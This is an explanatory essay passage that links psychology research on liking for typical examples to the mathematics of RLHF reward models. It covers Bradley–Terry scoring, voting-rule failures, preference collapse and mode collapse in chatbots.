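The prototype was the best-liked pattern in the pleasant family and the least-liked in the unpleasant one, although the students had never seen it next to any photograph. The differences were small, and one of the eight was too small to be reliable. In a third experiment, students sorted typical patterns faster in both families, but in the unpleasant family, faster sorting went with lower liking.

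Vogel and colleagues conclude that a typical member reminds people most strongly of its category, and so takes on more of their good or bad feelings about that category. They suggest that earlier studies found a general liking for prototypes because everyday experience is mildly pleasant on the whole, and people transfer some of that feeling to new things. This challenges the fluency explanation that Winkielman had helped to develop but doesn't refute it, since easy recognition could still give a slight pleasure that stronger associations outweigh.

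If averaging makes a face more typical of its category, Galton's composite of criminals should have looked especially criminal. Vogel and colleagues suggest that it no longer looked like a criminal, just like an ordinary person. For a maker, the lesson is to find out whether people like a category before aiming for the middle of it, because the most typical example of a disliked category, such as hold music, is probably worse than most of the others.

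### How far people share a taste

People like averaged faces partly because they largely agree about which faces they like. *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics* (Chamberlain, 2022) summarizes studies in which the neuroscientist Edward Vessel and colleagues measured how much people agree about several kinds of image. Participants chose between two pictures at a time, and the researchers compared each participant's preferences with everyone else's. Agreement was 46 percent for pictures of real scenes and 20 percent for abstract images. A later study with more kinds of image found agreement of 66 percent for faces, 29 percent for natural landscapes, 12 percent for architecture and 8 percent for visual art.

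In the earlier study, people's preferences were about as consistent over the session for abstract images as for real scenes. So people disagreed about abstract images because they had stable, differing tastes, not because they were choosing at random.

The research on faces may not apply well to paintings. Most of the experiments on averages used faces, the kind of image people agree about most, and paintings are the kind they agree about least. Hur and colleagues also found that tastes in paintings varied a lot. The experiments with watches, cars and piano playing do suggest that artifacts can benefit from being typical, but an average has less appeal to draw on when people share so little of their taste.

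The figures also help explain why Komar and Melamid painted landscapes for so many countries. Portraits aside, natural scenery is probably about as close as a painter can get to a subject of shared taste. But agreement of 29 percent still leaves a lot of room for people who would prefer another subject.

People can agree because they have had similar experiences as well as because they were born with similar tastes. Chamberlain describes a theory that people like a color to the extent that they like the things it reminds them of. The theory holds that people tend to like blue because it reminds them of clear skies and clean water, and dislike dark yellow because it reminds them of bodily waste. Researchers asked people what objects each color brought to mind and how much they liked those objects, and the answers predicted their favorite colors very well. Showing people pleasant or unpleasant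 objects of a certain color could also change how much they liked that color. But the same method failed to predict color preferences among the Himba of Namibia, so the theory may not hold everywhere.

### From typical to kitsch

The experiments suggest that an average within one well-liked category tends to please people mildly. The advantage was about a tenth of a point for blends of two faces and three or four tenths for dot patterns, both on nine-point scales. Averages of many faces do better than blends of two. An average across categories is riskier because it can put people off when they try to decide what it is.

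The mild appeal of the typical may also explain why makers who follow popular taste so often end up with kitsch. This is an inference, since none of these researchers studied kitsch. But a prototype comes close to meeting Kulka's three conditions. People recognize it fastest. If they like the category, as most people like lakes and kittens, they like the prototype most. And averaging removes whatever was individual about the examples, as it did with Repp's pianists, and with it the source of anything new.

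If this is right, the wanted paintings are a poor example of averaging, because Komar and Melamid put popular things side by side without blending them. Galton could blend faces by lining up the eyes, but a lake and George Washington have no matching features to line up. Averaging the composition and colors of a hundred calendar pictures of lakes would produce a duller picture than *America's Most Wanted*, but probably one that more people would hang on their walls.

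## Training one scorer on many people's ratings

AI developers train a reward model on people's choices between whole answers. The model can then score thousands of candidates, whereas blending a hundred calendar pictures produces only one more picture. Because raters see whole answers, they can react to how the parts fit together, which a poll about separate features doesn't let them do.

### From choices to scores

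*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking recent sources, since political positions can change. The rater preferred the second answer, but we can't tell from the choice whether the facts or the caution mattered more.

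Developers collect many such choices and put them into one dataset without regard to who made which. These are *pooled ratings*. The developers then look for the scores that best explain them, using the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952 that turns the gap between two options' scores into the probability that someone prefers one to the other. If answer A has score *r*(A) and answer B has score *r*(B), then

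P(A preferred to B) = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

A gap of 0 gives 50 percent, a gap of ln 2 (about 0.69) gives 67 percent, and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent.

To fit the scores, developers minimize a *loss*, which is large when the formula gave a low probability to the choices people made:

loss = −Σ log [1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser)))]

The sum runs over all the choices in the dataset. A choice adds 0.13 to the loss if the winner's score is 2 higher than the loser's, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the winner's score is 2 lower. If two-thirds of people prefer A to B, and there are no other answers, the loss is lowest when A's score is ln 2 higher than B's, because the predicted share of people who prefer A is then also two-thirds.

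The reward model has to score new answers too, so developers build it from a language model, replacing the final layer with one that outputs a single number. The model turns each request and answer into a list of features (4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B), and the score can be as simple as a weighted sum of them.

Liu, Shi and Sun point out that the choices determine only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the predictions. So a high score means that people would tend to pick an answer over the alternatives, not that they would find it acceptable.

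### The case for pooling

Raters misread answers, get tired and click the wrong button, but pooling their ratings cancels much of this noise. If one answer is better and each rater independently picks it 60 percent of the time, the majority of 101 raters will pick it about 98 percent of the time. Developers can rarely afford 101 ratings of the same pair, but a reward model gets some of the same benefit from similar pairs. A mistaken choice about one rambling answer has little effect when there are hundreds of correct choices about other rambling answers.

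*The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste* (Müller-Trede, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2018) found that pooling can help even with taste, where there may be no right answer. Its two laboratory studies, the first with 108 participants, examined how well people can predict their own enjoyment of pieces of music and short films. A summary by IESE, Müller-Trede's business school, reports that a crowd's average opinion can help predict how much an individual will enjoy something.

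The benefit depends on how discriminating people's tastes are, how diverse the crowd is, and how similar its preferences are to the individual's. Opera lovers' ratings are a poor guide for someone who can't stand opera. Predicting how much people will like a film is also easier than finding their favorite. Each film's average rating could be within a point of everyone's own rating, and the film with the highest average could still be nobody's favorite.

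With enough data, and leaving aside some unusual distributions, a scorer trained on pooled choices can sometimes rank answers correctly by how much people like them on average. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for cases where people's reactions vary around each answer's average in the same way for every answer, and independently from one answer to the next. That assumption seems a reasonable approximation when answers differ mainly in quality. It fails when one answer divides people and another mildly pleases everyone.

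### The voting rule inside the scorer

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when people disagree, the fitted score ranks answers exactly as the Borda count does, by how often each answer beats the others across all voters. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a scorer that can give each answer any score.

The reason is fairly simple. When the loss is as low as possible, the formula must predict the right total number of wins for each answer, because otherwise raising or lowering that answer's score would reduce the loss. An answer's predicted wins increase with its score, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score. (The full proof also includes a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't change the order.)

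Counting wins can give a different result from a majority vote. Suppose three people rank three answers X, Y, Z, and two people rank them Y, Z, X. X would beat either rival by three votes to two. But everyone prefers Y to Z, so Y wins seven of its ten comparisons while X wins six, and the scorer puts Y first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats this as one of the failures that reward models inherit from the Borda count.

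Whether ranking Y first is a failure depends on how strongly people feel. If the three people like Y almost as much as X, and the other two hate X, Y is the better choice for the group. But if the three value X at 10, Y at 1 and Z at 0, while the other two value Y at 2, Z at 1 and X at 0, X averages 6 and Y averages 1.4. A majority vote on any pair would pick the answer with the higher average, but the scorer still puts Y first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist.

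The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the three people who like X best pretend to prefer Z to Y, X still has six wins, but Y drops to four and Z rises to five, so X comes first. Users who rate answers to shape a product they rely on might do this, though paid raters who never use the chatbot probably have little reason to.

The scores also depend on which pairs the developers ask about. If they ask mostly about X and Y, X will score higher, because it wins that comparison. So two teams could get honest ratings from the same five people and still train scorers that give different answers the top score.

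### An answer that wins without being anyone's favorite

Suppose people ask a chatbot for a toast to a retiring colleague. Answer A is funny, B is sentimental, C is short, and D is a little of each. Three equally large groups rank them from best to worst:

- A, D, B, C
- B, D, C, A
- C, D, A, B

D beats A in the two groups whose favorite isn't A, and it beats B and C in the same way, so it wins two-thirds of its comparisons with each rival. If we set the scores of A, B and C to 0, the best-fitting score for D is ln 2, which makes D the highest-scoring option even though it is nobody's first choice.

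The rankings don't show whether D is a good compromise, because they leave out how strongly people feel. The table gives two possibilities. In the first, people value the four answers, from favorite to least favorite, at 10, 9, 1 and 0, so they like their second choice nearly as much as their favorite. In the second, the values are 10, 1, 0.5 and 0, so they care about little except their favorite.

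| | Comparisons won | Fitted score | Average liking (10, 9, 1, 0) | Average liking (10, 1, 0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 67% | 0.69 | 9 | 1 |
| A, B or C | 44% | 0 | 3.67 | 3.5 |

The comparisons are the same in both cases, but D is the best answer on average in the first and the worst in the second. If people would value having no toast at 2, everyone would accept D in the first case and nobody would in the second. Any method that uses only these comparisons must rank D the same way in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that comparisons alone, however many there are, can't always recover average liking.

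In their more realistic example, a company trains a chatbot to help high school students apply to college, and most of its customers come from well-off families. These students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. That saves most users a little time, but a poorer student could miss the chance to go to college.

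Giving more weight to intense preferences would help here, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A rule that ignores intensity at least prevents a few people from outvoting everyone else by caring more or pretending to care more.

### What noisy choices add

So far we have assumed that everyone always picks the answer they like better. Real people are less consistent, which helps because how often they pick an answer indicates how strongly they prefer it. Someone who slightly prefers one toast might pick it 60 percent of the time, while someone who loves it and hates the other will almost always pick it.

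Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study this by giving each person their own Bradley–Terry model. Each person likes each answer by some amount between 0 and 1, and a number β sets how consistently people pick the answer they like more. The probability that someone picks one answer over another is 1 / (1 + e^(−β*d*)), where *d* is how much more they like it. With β = 5, a person picks the answer they like more 99 percent of the time when *d* is 1, the largest possible gap, and 62 percent of the time when *d* is 0.1. With β = 50, they pick it 99 percent of the time even when *d* is 0.1.

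Dividing the values of the toasts by 10 puts them on this scale. D then wins the following share of its comparisons with each rival:

| | Perfectly consistent choices | β = 50 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second choice nearly as good as the favorite | 67% | 67% | 78% |
| Second choice much worse than the favorite | 67% | 64% | 40% |

With β = 5, D wins most of its comparisons when it is the best answer on average and loses most of them when it is the worst, so the scorer ranks it correctly in both cases. With β = 50, people choose so consistently that even weak preferences look strong, and the scorer puts D first even when it is the worst on average.

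Noise in people's choices only partly reveals how strongly they feel, because someone who already picks an answer 99 percent of the time can hardly pick it more often, however much more they like it. With β = 5, a person with a preference gap of 1 picks their preferred answer 99 percent of the time, 49 points above an even split. A person with a gap of 0.1 picks theirs 62 percent of the time, 12 points above. So four people who slightly prefer the other answer roughly cancel out one person who feels ten times as strongly as each of them.

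Gölz and colleagues measure the remaining loss by what they call *distortion*. This is the highest average liking that any choice of answers could achieve, divided by the average liking that a method achieves, in the worst case. A perfect method has a distortion of 1. They prove that if each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

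(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

With β = 5, the unavoidable minimum distortion is about 2.5, so in the worst case people get about 40 percent of the average liking they could have had, even with unlimited data. If a developer picks the answer with the highest Bradley–Terry score, the distortion is at most the square of that minimum, or about 6.4 for β = 5. For large β, the distortion from this method is at least about β, roughly twice the minimum.

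An alternative called Nash learning reaches the minimum. It looks for a mixture of answers that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other mixture, rather than scoring answers one by one.

The results for reward models get much worse when training can move the chatbot only so far from its starting point, as is usually the case. In a version of an example from Gölz and colleagues, β = 5 and 97 percent of people value an "excellent" answer at 1, a "passable" one at 0.2 and a "niche" one at 0. The other 3 percent value "niche" at 1 and the other two at 0. "Passable" then wins 3.2 percent of its comparisons with "excellent", and "niche" wins 3.6 percent. If nearly all comparisons involve "excellent", "niche" gets a higher score than "passable".

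This does no harm while the chatbot can give the excellent answer. If the limit rules that answer out, the chatbot will mostly give the niche one, which people value at 0.03 on average, instead of the passable one, which they value at 0.19. People would have preferred the passable answer in 71 percent of direct comparisons between the two, but the developers hardly ever asked for one. In cases like this, the distortion can grow exponentially with β, and for some ways of choosing pairs it is unbounded.

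The same mathematics applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' choices. The ranking can depend on which pairs people see, so Gölz and colleagues are concerned that the leaderboard shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often than others.

These are worst cases, and they don't show how much real chatbots lose. The hopeful part of the argument also assumes that everyone has the same β. If β varies, a distracted rater who clicks almost at random looks like an attentive one who hardly cares, and a decisive rater looks like a passionate one. Developers could partly distinguish these raters by collecting many choices from each and recording who made each choice.

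### Ranking against a unanimous preference

D was nobody's favorite, but most people preferred it to each alternative. It would be more worrying if a scorer ranked one answer above another that everyone preferred. The Borda count can't do this, because it always gives the higher score to the answer everyone prefers. But a real reward model has to calculate each score from the answer's features, and this restriction can break the guarantee.

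In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a wide class of similar losses, can produce a scorer that ranks one answer above another that every rater prefers. The proof assumes that each answer has a fixed list of features, and that the scorer and the raters all rank answers by a weighted sum of those features, with each rater using their own weights. It also assumes that the developers see every rater's complete ranking.

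Their example is easier to follow if we call the two features detail and warmth. Two-thirds of raters like detail and warmth equally. The other third want as little detail as possible and don't care about warmth. There are three answers:

| | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 3 | 1 |
| Medium | 2 | 1 |
| Curt | 1 | 0 |

The majority ranks long first, medium second and curt last, and the minority ranks them in reverse. Raters therefore split two to one on every pair, and the best-fitting scores are equally spaced. A weighted sum of detail and warmth can produce equal spacing here only if warmth has a weight of zero, so the scorer uses only detail, with a weight of about 0.47.

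Suppose each answer also comes in a second, nearly identical version. The second version of the curt answer has slightly less detail and gains twice as much warmth as it loses in detail. The majority prefers it to the original because the added warmth outweighs the lost detail, and the minority prefers it because it has less detail. But the scorer gives almost no weight to warmth, so it ranks the second version below the original.

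*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) attributes this to a limit on the scorer's weights. When raters disagree, large score gaps increase the loss, so the scorer can't give every feature a large weight. Comparisons between very different answers, and kinds of comparison that come up often, have the most influence on which features get large weights. A unanimous preference between two nearly identical answers has almost no influence.

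They also tested whether a more flexible scorer would solve the problem. For polynomials of any fixed degree, and for simple neural networks of any fixed width with suitable limits on their weights, they found examples where unanimity still fails. But each example is built to make a scorer of a given size fail. The one for polynomials of degree 2 needs eight answers, and the one for degree 10 needs 112. A scorer flexible enough to give each of those answers its own score would get them right.

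In these examples the misranked answers are nearly identical, so choosing the wrong one makes very little difference to people. Unanimity is also rare in a large group of raters. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore think the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles. For example, a scorer trained on helpfulness and harmlessness could give a higher score to an answer that is both less helpful and more harmful.

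Better data might prevent this. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under some further assumptions, a weighted-sum scorer respects unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly and all differences are equally large. Real data is far from meeting these conditions, but developers can choose which comparisons to collect. Ge and colleagues propose replacing the loss with a voting rule that never goes against a unanimous preference. It ranks answers by how many others each one beats in a majority vote, as far as a weighted sum allows. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes another algorithm, which produced fewer violations than a weighted-sum Bradley–Terry model on both artificial and real data.

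### Richer features and circular preferences

Giving the scorer more features removes some of these failures but exposes other disagreements. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a scorer's error into *embedding loss*, which comes from treating different answers as the same, and *agreement cost*, which comes from preferences that no set of scores can reproduce.

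The toasts show both. Two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If the scorer's features can't distinguish A from C, it must give them the same score and wrongly predict an even split. If it can distinguish all three, it would need score gaps of ln 2 from A to B, B to C, and C to A. But the gaps around a cycle must add up to zero, and these add up to 3 ln 2. The best it can do is give all three the same score and predict an even split for every pair.

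Dong and colleagues tested this on artificial data and on people's preferences among jokes, kinds of sushi and chatbot answers. As they added features, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose. Total error was often lowest with a medium number of features, which they take as evidence of a tradeoff.

That last step is questionable. New features that only add information can't raise the lowest achievable total error, because a scorer doesn't have to use them. If the measured total did go up, the cause must be imperfect fitting or limits on the scores. A safer conclusion is that better features can't remove the error that comes from circular preferences.

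This failure differs from the one Ge and colleagues found, in which a scorer with too few features can go against something everyone wants. Dong and colleagues show that even a scorer with perfect features can't represent a group that has no consistent ranking.

### Larger and more varied groups of raters

Adding raters should average out more noise, but it also brings in more varied tastes. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects using simulated robots. Raters compared pairs of movement sequences, and the researchers trained scorers on their choices, then used the scorers to train the robots. They drew on 10, 25, 50 or 100 raters but kept the total number of comparisons the same, so a larger group added variety without adding data.

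The performance of robots trained with a single scorer fell sharply as the number of raters grew. It hardly changed for robots trained with Yuan and colleagues' alternative, a mixture of four scorers with weights that depend on the movement. The two methods performed about equally well with 10 raters. With 100, the single scorer averaged 77.4 on the running and hopping tasks and the mixture averaged 84.3. Going from one scorer to two accounted for 4.2 points of the difference.

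The mixture doesn't use information about who made each choice, and it still gives every movement one final score. So it can't give different raters what they each want, and some of its advantage may come simply from being a larger model. The tie with 10 raters is evidence against that explanation but doesn't rule it out. The mixture also did worse at opening a door, where the researchers think raters mostly agreed on what mattered. Robots trained with the mixture succeeded 75 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for those trained with the single scorer.

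It is unclear how far this applies to chatbots. A hopping robot either stays up or falls over, so its raters share a goal. A varied group may mostly add confusion about that goal, whereas people who want different toasts have different goals. A developer who hires more raters also usually gets more comparisons, but these experiments deliberately kept the number of comparisons from rising.

### Detecting disagreement in the data

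The most direct way to find disagreement is to have several people judge the same pair, and have some of them judge it again later. If people often contradict each other but rarely contradict themselves, they have different tastes, whereas if they contradict themselves just as often, the problem is noise. Datasets with one rating per pair can't show the difference, since a 67 percent win rate could mean that everyone mildly prefers one answer or that a third of people firmly prefer the other.

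Developers can also check for circular preferences among any three answers by converting the win rates into the score gaps they imply and adding the gaps up around the circle. If the total is far from zero, no single set of scores fits the win rates. The total can be zero even when people disagree. For example, D's wins over A, B and C fit the formula perfectly, although a third of people prefer the other answer in each comparison.

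A scorer that predicts choices badly is weaker evidence of noise or disagreement among raters. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten models on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic of people's choices between chatbot answers. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, all ten scored below 0.74. The best score rose to 0.84 when the researchers also gave the models each answer's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal and how closely it matched the request. So the models had been missing patterns that the raters shared.

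Siththaranjan and colleagues built a scorer that estimates disagreement directly by giving each answer a range of likely scores instead of a single score. An answer that some people love and others hate will sometimes beat strong rivals and sometimes lose to weak ones, and a wide range fits that pattern better than a single middling score. The researchers then calculated *r*², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers. The rest comes from factors missing from the scorer's input, such as who the rater was or what they were asked to judge.

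They tested this on HH-RLHF, because its raters had judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The scorer wasn't given the criterion used for each pair. Its *r*² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The lower combined figure showed that the scorer had detected something dividing the choices. A second version of the scorer gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 on the same three sets.

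The value 0.53 appears in both sets of results, once for mixed data and once for data with a single criterion. So developers can't treat any particular *r*² as proof of disagreement, and can only compare values from the same kind of scorer. The measure also can't separate differences in taste from raters' own inconsistency. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend reading the individual answers with the widest ranges, which should usually show whether people were confused or wanted different things.

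## Optimizing an output against the pooled score

When developers train a chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers, it can end up almost always giving one answer over another that scores only slightly lower, even if every score is accurate.

### From scores to probabilities

Developers usually don't push the score as high as it will go, because the chatbot might drift into strange text that happens to score well. They maximize the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is β times the *KL divergence*, which is the average of log(P_new(*y*) / P_start(*y*)) over the answers *y* that the chatbot gives. (This β is a training setting, unrelated to the β that described how consistently people choose.)

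At the best balance, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. So *r*(*y*) − β log(P_new(*y*) / P_start(*y*)) must be the same for every answer, which gives the standard solution:

P_new(*y*) ∝ P_start(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

An answer's new probability is therefore proportional to its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its score. A smaller β moves the chatbot further from its starting point.

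Suppose 70 percent of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the model initially gives each answer half the time. The Bradley–Terry scores differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With β = 1, the odds of A are 7 to 3, so the model gives A 70 percent of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds are (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1, so the model gives A 99.98 percent of the time.

| People who prefer A | Chance of A, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
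|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. Real training usually stops before reaching the optimum, so these figures describe what training moves toward, not what every chatbot does.

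Giving nearly everyone A may be reasonable. If the chatbot doesn't know who is asking, always giving A suits 70 percent of people. Giving A 70 percent of the time and B otherwise suits only 58 percent (0.7² + 0.3²), because some people who want A get B and some who want B get A. If the 30 percent for B were mostly careless clicks, A is the better answer.

Variety matters more when people ask repeatedly or when the first answer might fail. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a hard geometry problem where 60 percent of the preferred solutions use one technique and 40 percent use another. If only the second technique works, a model that always tries the first will fail on every attempt.

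The effect on people also depends on how strongly they feel. In the earlier example of a retirement toast, three groups each had their own favorite (A, B or C), but a bit-of-everything toast, D, beat each of those by two to one. D's score was ln 2 and the others' was 0. If the model starts by giving all four equally often, optimization has these results:

| | Chance of D | Average liking if second choices are nearly as good | Average liking if second choices are much worse |
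|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| β = 1 | 40% | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| β = 0.1 | 99.7% | 9.0 | 1.0 |

In the last column, training makes people worse off than they were with a random toast, even though the scores fit the comparisons perfectly. If they value having no toast at 2, the chatbot now almost always gives them a toast they all find unacceptable.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call it *preference collapse* when a chatbot virtually ignores what a minority prefers. They trace it to the starting model. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer answer A to answer B, but the starting model gives A only 1 percent of the time. The result depends on β, which sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting behavior. With β = 1, the trained model keeps most of the original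 imbalance and gives A 2.3 percent of the time. With β = 0.1, it exaggerates the majority's preference and gives A 98 percent of the time. A β of about 0.16 would produce 70 percent, but only for this pair of answers.

Such imbalances seem to be common. When Xiao and colleagues drew random pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, the model often put nearly all the probability on one of the two, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect length is part of the reason. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so any particular long answer is much less likely than a short one.

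To fix this, Xiao and colleagues replace the usual penalty for departing from the starting model with a reward for variety, which makes an answer's probability proportional to exp(*r*(*y*)). That would match people's preferences exactly if every possible answer were sensible. But most strings of words are gibberish, so they apply the new rule only to answers that are reasonably likely under the starting model, and keep the usual penalty for the rest.

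This version reduced the measured gap between the chatbot's preferences and the reward model's (0 is a perfect match) from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for a smaller model. With another setting of β, the gap for Llama fell only from 1.53 to 1.33.

It also had drawbacks. In the comparison that went from 2.23 to 1.57, the chatbot's probabilities for pairs of answers matched people's preferences better, but the average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the text became less predictable word by word. Entropy, the researchers' own measure of variety, fell from 1.05 to 0.79.

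Slocum and colleagues propose a different method, which keeps the tie to the starting model but controls variety with a separate setting. In theory, one value of that setting gives each view its proportional share, but quality fell at that value, and the method worked best at an intermediate one. They suggest that noise is one reason. Raters disagreed 37 percent of the time in the data they used, and a model that reproduces all of that disagreement also reproduces the raters' mistakes.

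### Why familiar text wins

So far the raters have had real preferences between A and B. But for many requests, such as a joke about coffee, hundreds of answers are about equally good. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that training still concentrates a model's answers on a few of them because raters have a *typicality bias*, a tendency to favor familiar text. Psychologists would expect this bias, since people tend to like what is easy to take in.

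The argument treats the score as true usefulness plus a bonus for typical text:

*r*(*y*) = *r*_true(*y*) + α log P_start(*y*)

Here α is the strength of the bias, and the starting model's own probability serves as the measure of how typical a text is. Putting this score into the standard solution gives

P_new(*y*) ∝ P_start(*y*)^(1 + α/β) × exp(*r*_true(*y*)/β)

If several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, and training only raises their starting probabilities to a power greater than 1. Suppose the starting model chooses among three equally good jokes 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the power is 4, and the shares become 94, 6 and less than 0.1 percent, even though nobody thought the first joke was funnier. This is a form of *mode collapse*, in which a trained model gives a few near-identical outputs where many different ones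 would be good.

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates the bias from 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The more typical answer in a pair tended to get a higher rating for helpfulness, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which language model measured typicality.

This is good evidence that typical answers get better ratings, but not that α is exactly 0.57. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more typical. The researchers also measured typicality per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so 0.57 can't go straight into the formula.

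Their proposed fix needs no training. Instead of asking for a joke, the user asks for five jokes with the probability of each. The idea is that the most likely reply to "tell me a joke" is one particular joke, while the most likely reply to the longer request is a varied list. In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse on an automatic measure. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

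| | One at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also gives reason to doubt that asking for probabilities helps. On simple questions with many possible answers, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 93 percent of the possibilities when the prompt just asked for all of them, and 87 percent when it also asked for probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92 and 94 percent. Those questions are a poor test of creative writing, where the probabilities seem to help more. But both kinds of list show that a trained chatbot can still produce much of the variety it seems to have lost.

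### How similar the answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind*. They had 25 language models each answer 100 open-ended requests, based on real chatbot conversations, 50 times per request, with settings meant to encourage variety. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical.

In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When the 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, most answers called it a river, and a smaller group called it a weaver. Two models from the same company wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

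Answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but they aren't a fair baseline, because any two descriptions of an iPhone case have a lot in common. A better baseline would be the similarity of 50 answers from 50 people, since people also say that time is a river.

Characters' names are easier to compare with real life. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages. When the models chose names freely, the average model gave its most common name to more than a fifth of its named characters. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common names in every language. Leo is popular in France, but it accounted for 16.6 percent of characters in the French stories and only 0.7 percent of French births.

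Asking the models to avoid clichéd names made no reliable difference. Banning each model's 20 favorites made other names common instead. One model named 44 characters Hemlock, and the share of names in the English stories that belong to real people fell from 52 percent to 20 percent. Having the model suggest several sets of names for each story, and rejecting those it had already used too often, cut the chance that two random characters shared a name from 7.3 percent to 0.4 percent.

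Three readers compared some of the stories without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred the less repetitive names in six of eight comparisons with a clear result, but found the original stories more creative in seven of ten. Neither result is statistically reliable, and one of the readers was a researcher on the project.

Still, it makes sense that readers didn't much mind the name Elara. It is a good name for one character and becomes tiresome only when it recurs across several stories. A rater who compares two stories at a time doesn't see that thousands of others use the same name, so the ratings can't reflect that repetition. Raters can choose honestly and sensibly each time, and the collection of stories can still be one that no reader would want.

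### Other causes of sameness

These studies measured finished chatbots, so they don't show that optimizing a score caused the repetition. Some of it may come from the text models are first trained on, which often describes time as a river. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models from different companies may resemble each other because they were trained on the same data or on each other's output.

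Another possible cause is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which developers train a model to imitate sample answers, usually before they use a reward model. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a study that traced one model's habit of writing about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in the data used after its initial training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that some model families lose most of their variety during supervised fine-tuning and others during preference training. One study it reviews found that RLHF made summaries less varied but had no meaningful effect on variety when models followed general instructions.

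Skobelev and colleagues' explanation is that models often have too few examples to learn how varied people are. Suppose people answer a question yes and no equally often, so two random people agree half the time. A model trained on a small sample might learn an 80/20 split, and another, trained on a different sample, 20/80. The average of the two models is right, but two answers from the same model agree 68 percent of the time. Small samples can also have the opposite effect if a model starts out too varied.

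Before further training, three of four small chatbots tested on three large opinion surveys repeated answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did, while the fourth was close to the human level. On programming tasks, two of the four were more varied than human programmers. After training on about 3,000 survey examples, all four were within 10 percent of the human level on every survey, though the fourth first became much too repetitive.

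So language models don't have to be repetitive. But these models learned by imitating people's answers, not by maximizing a score. More examples make an imitator's answers more like people's, whereas a chatbot trained with β = 0.1 will still turn a 70/30 split into 99.98/0.02, however many ratings its developers collect.

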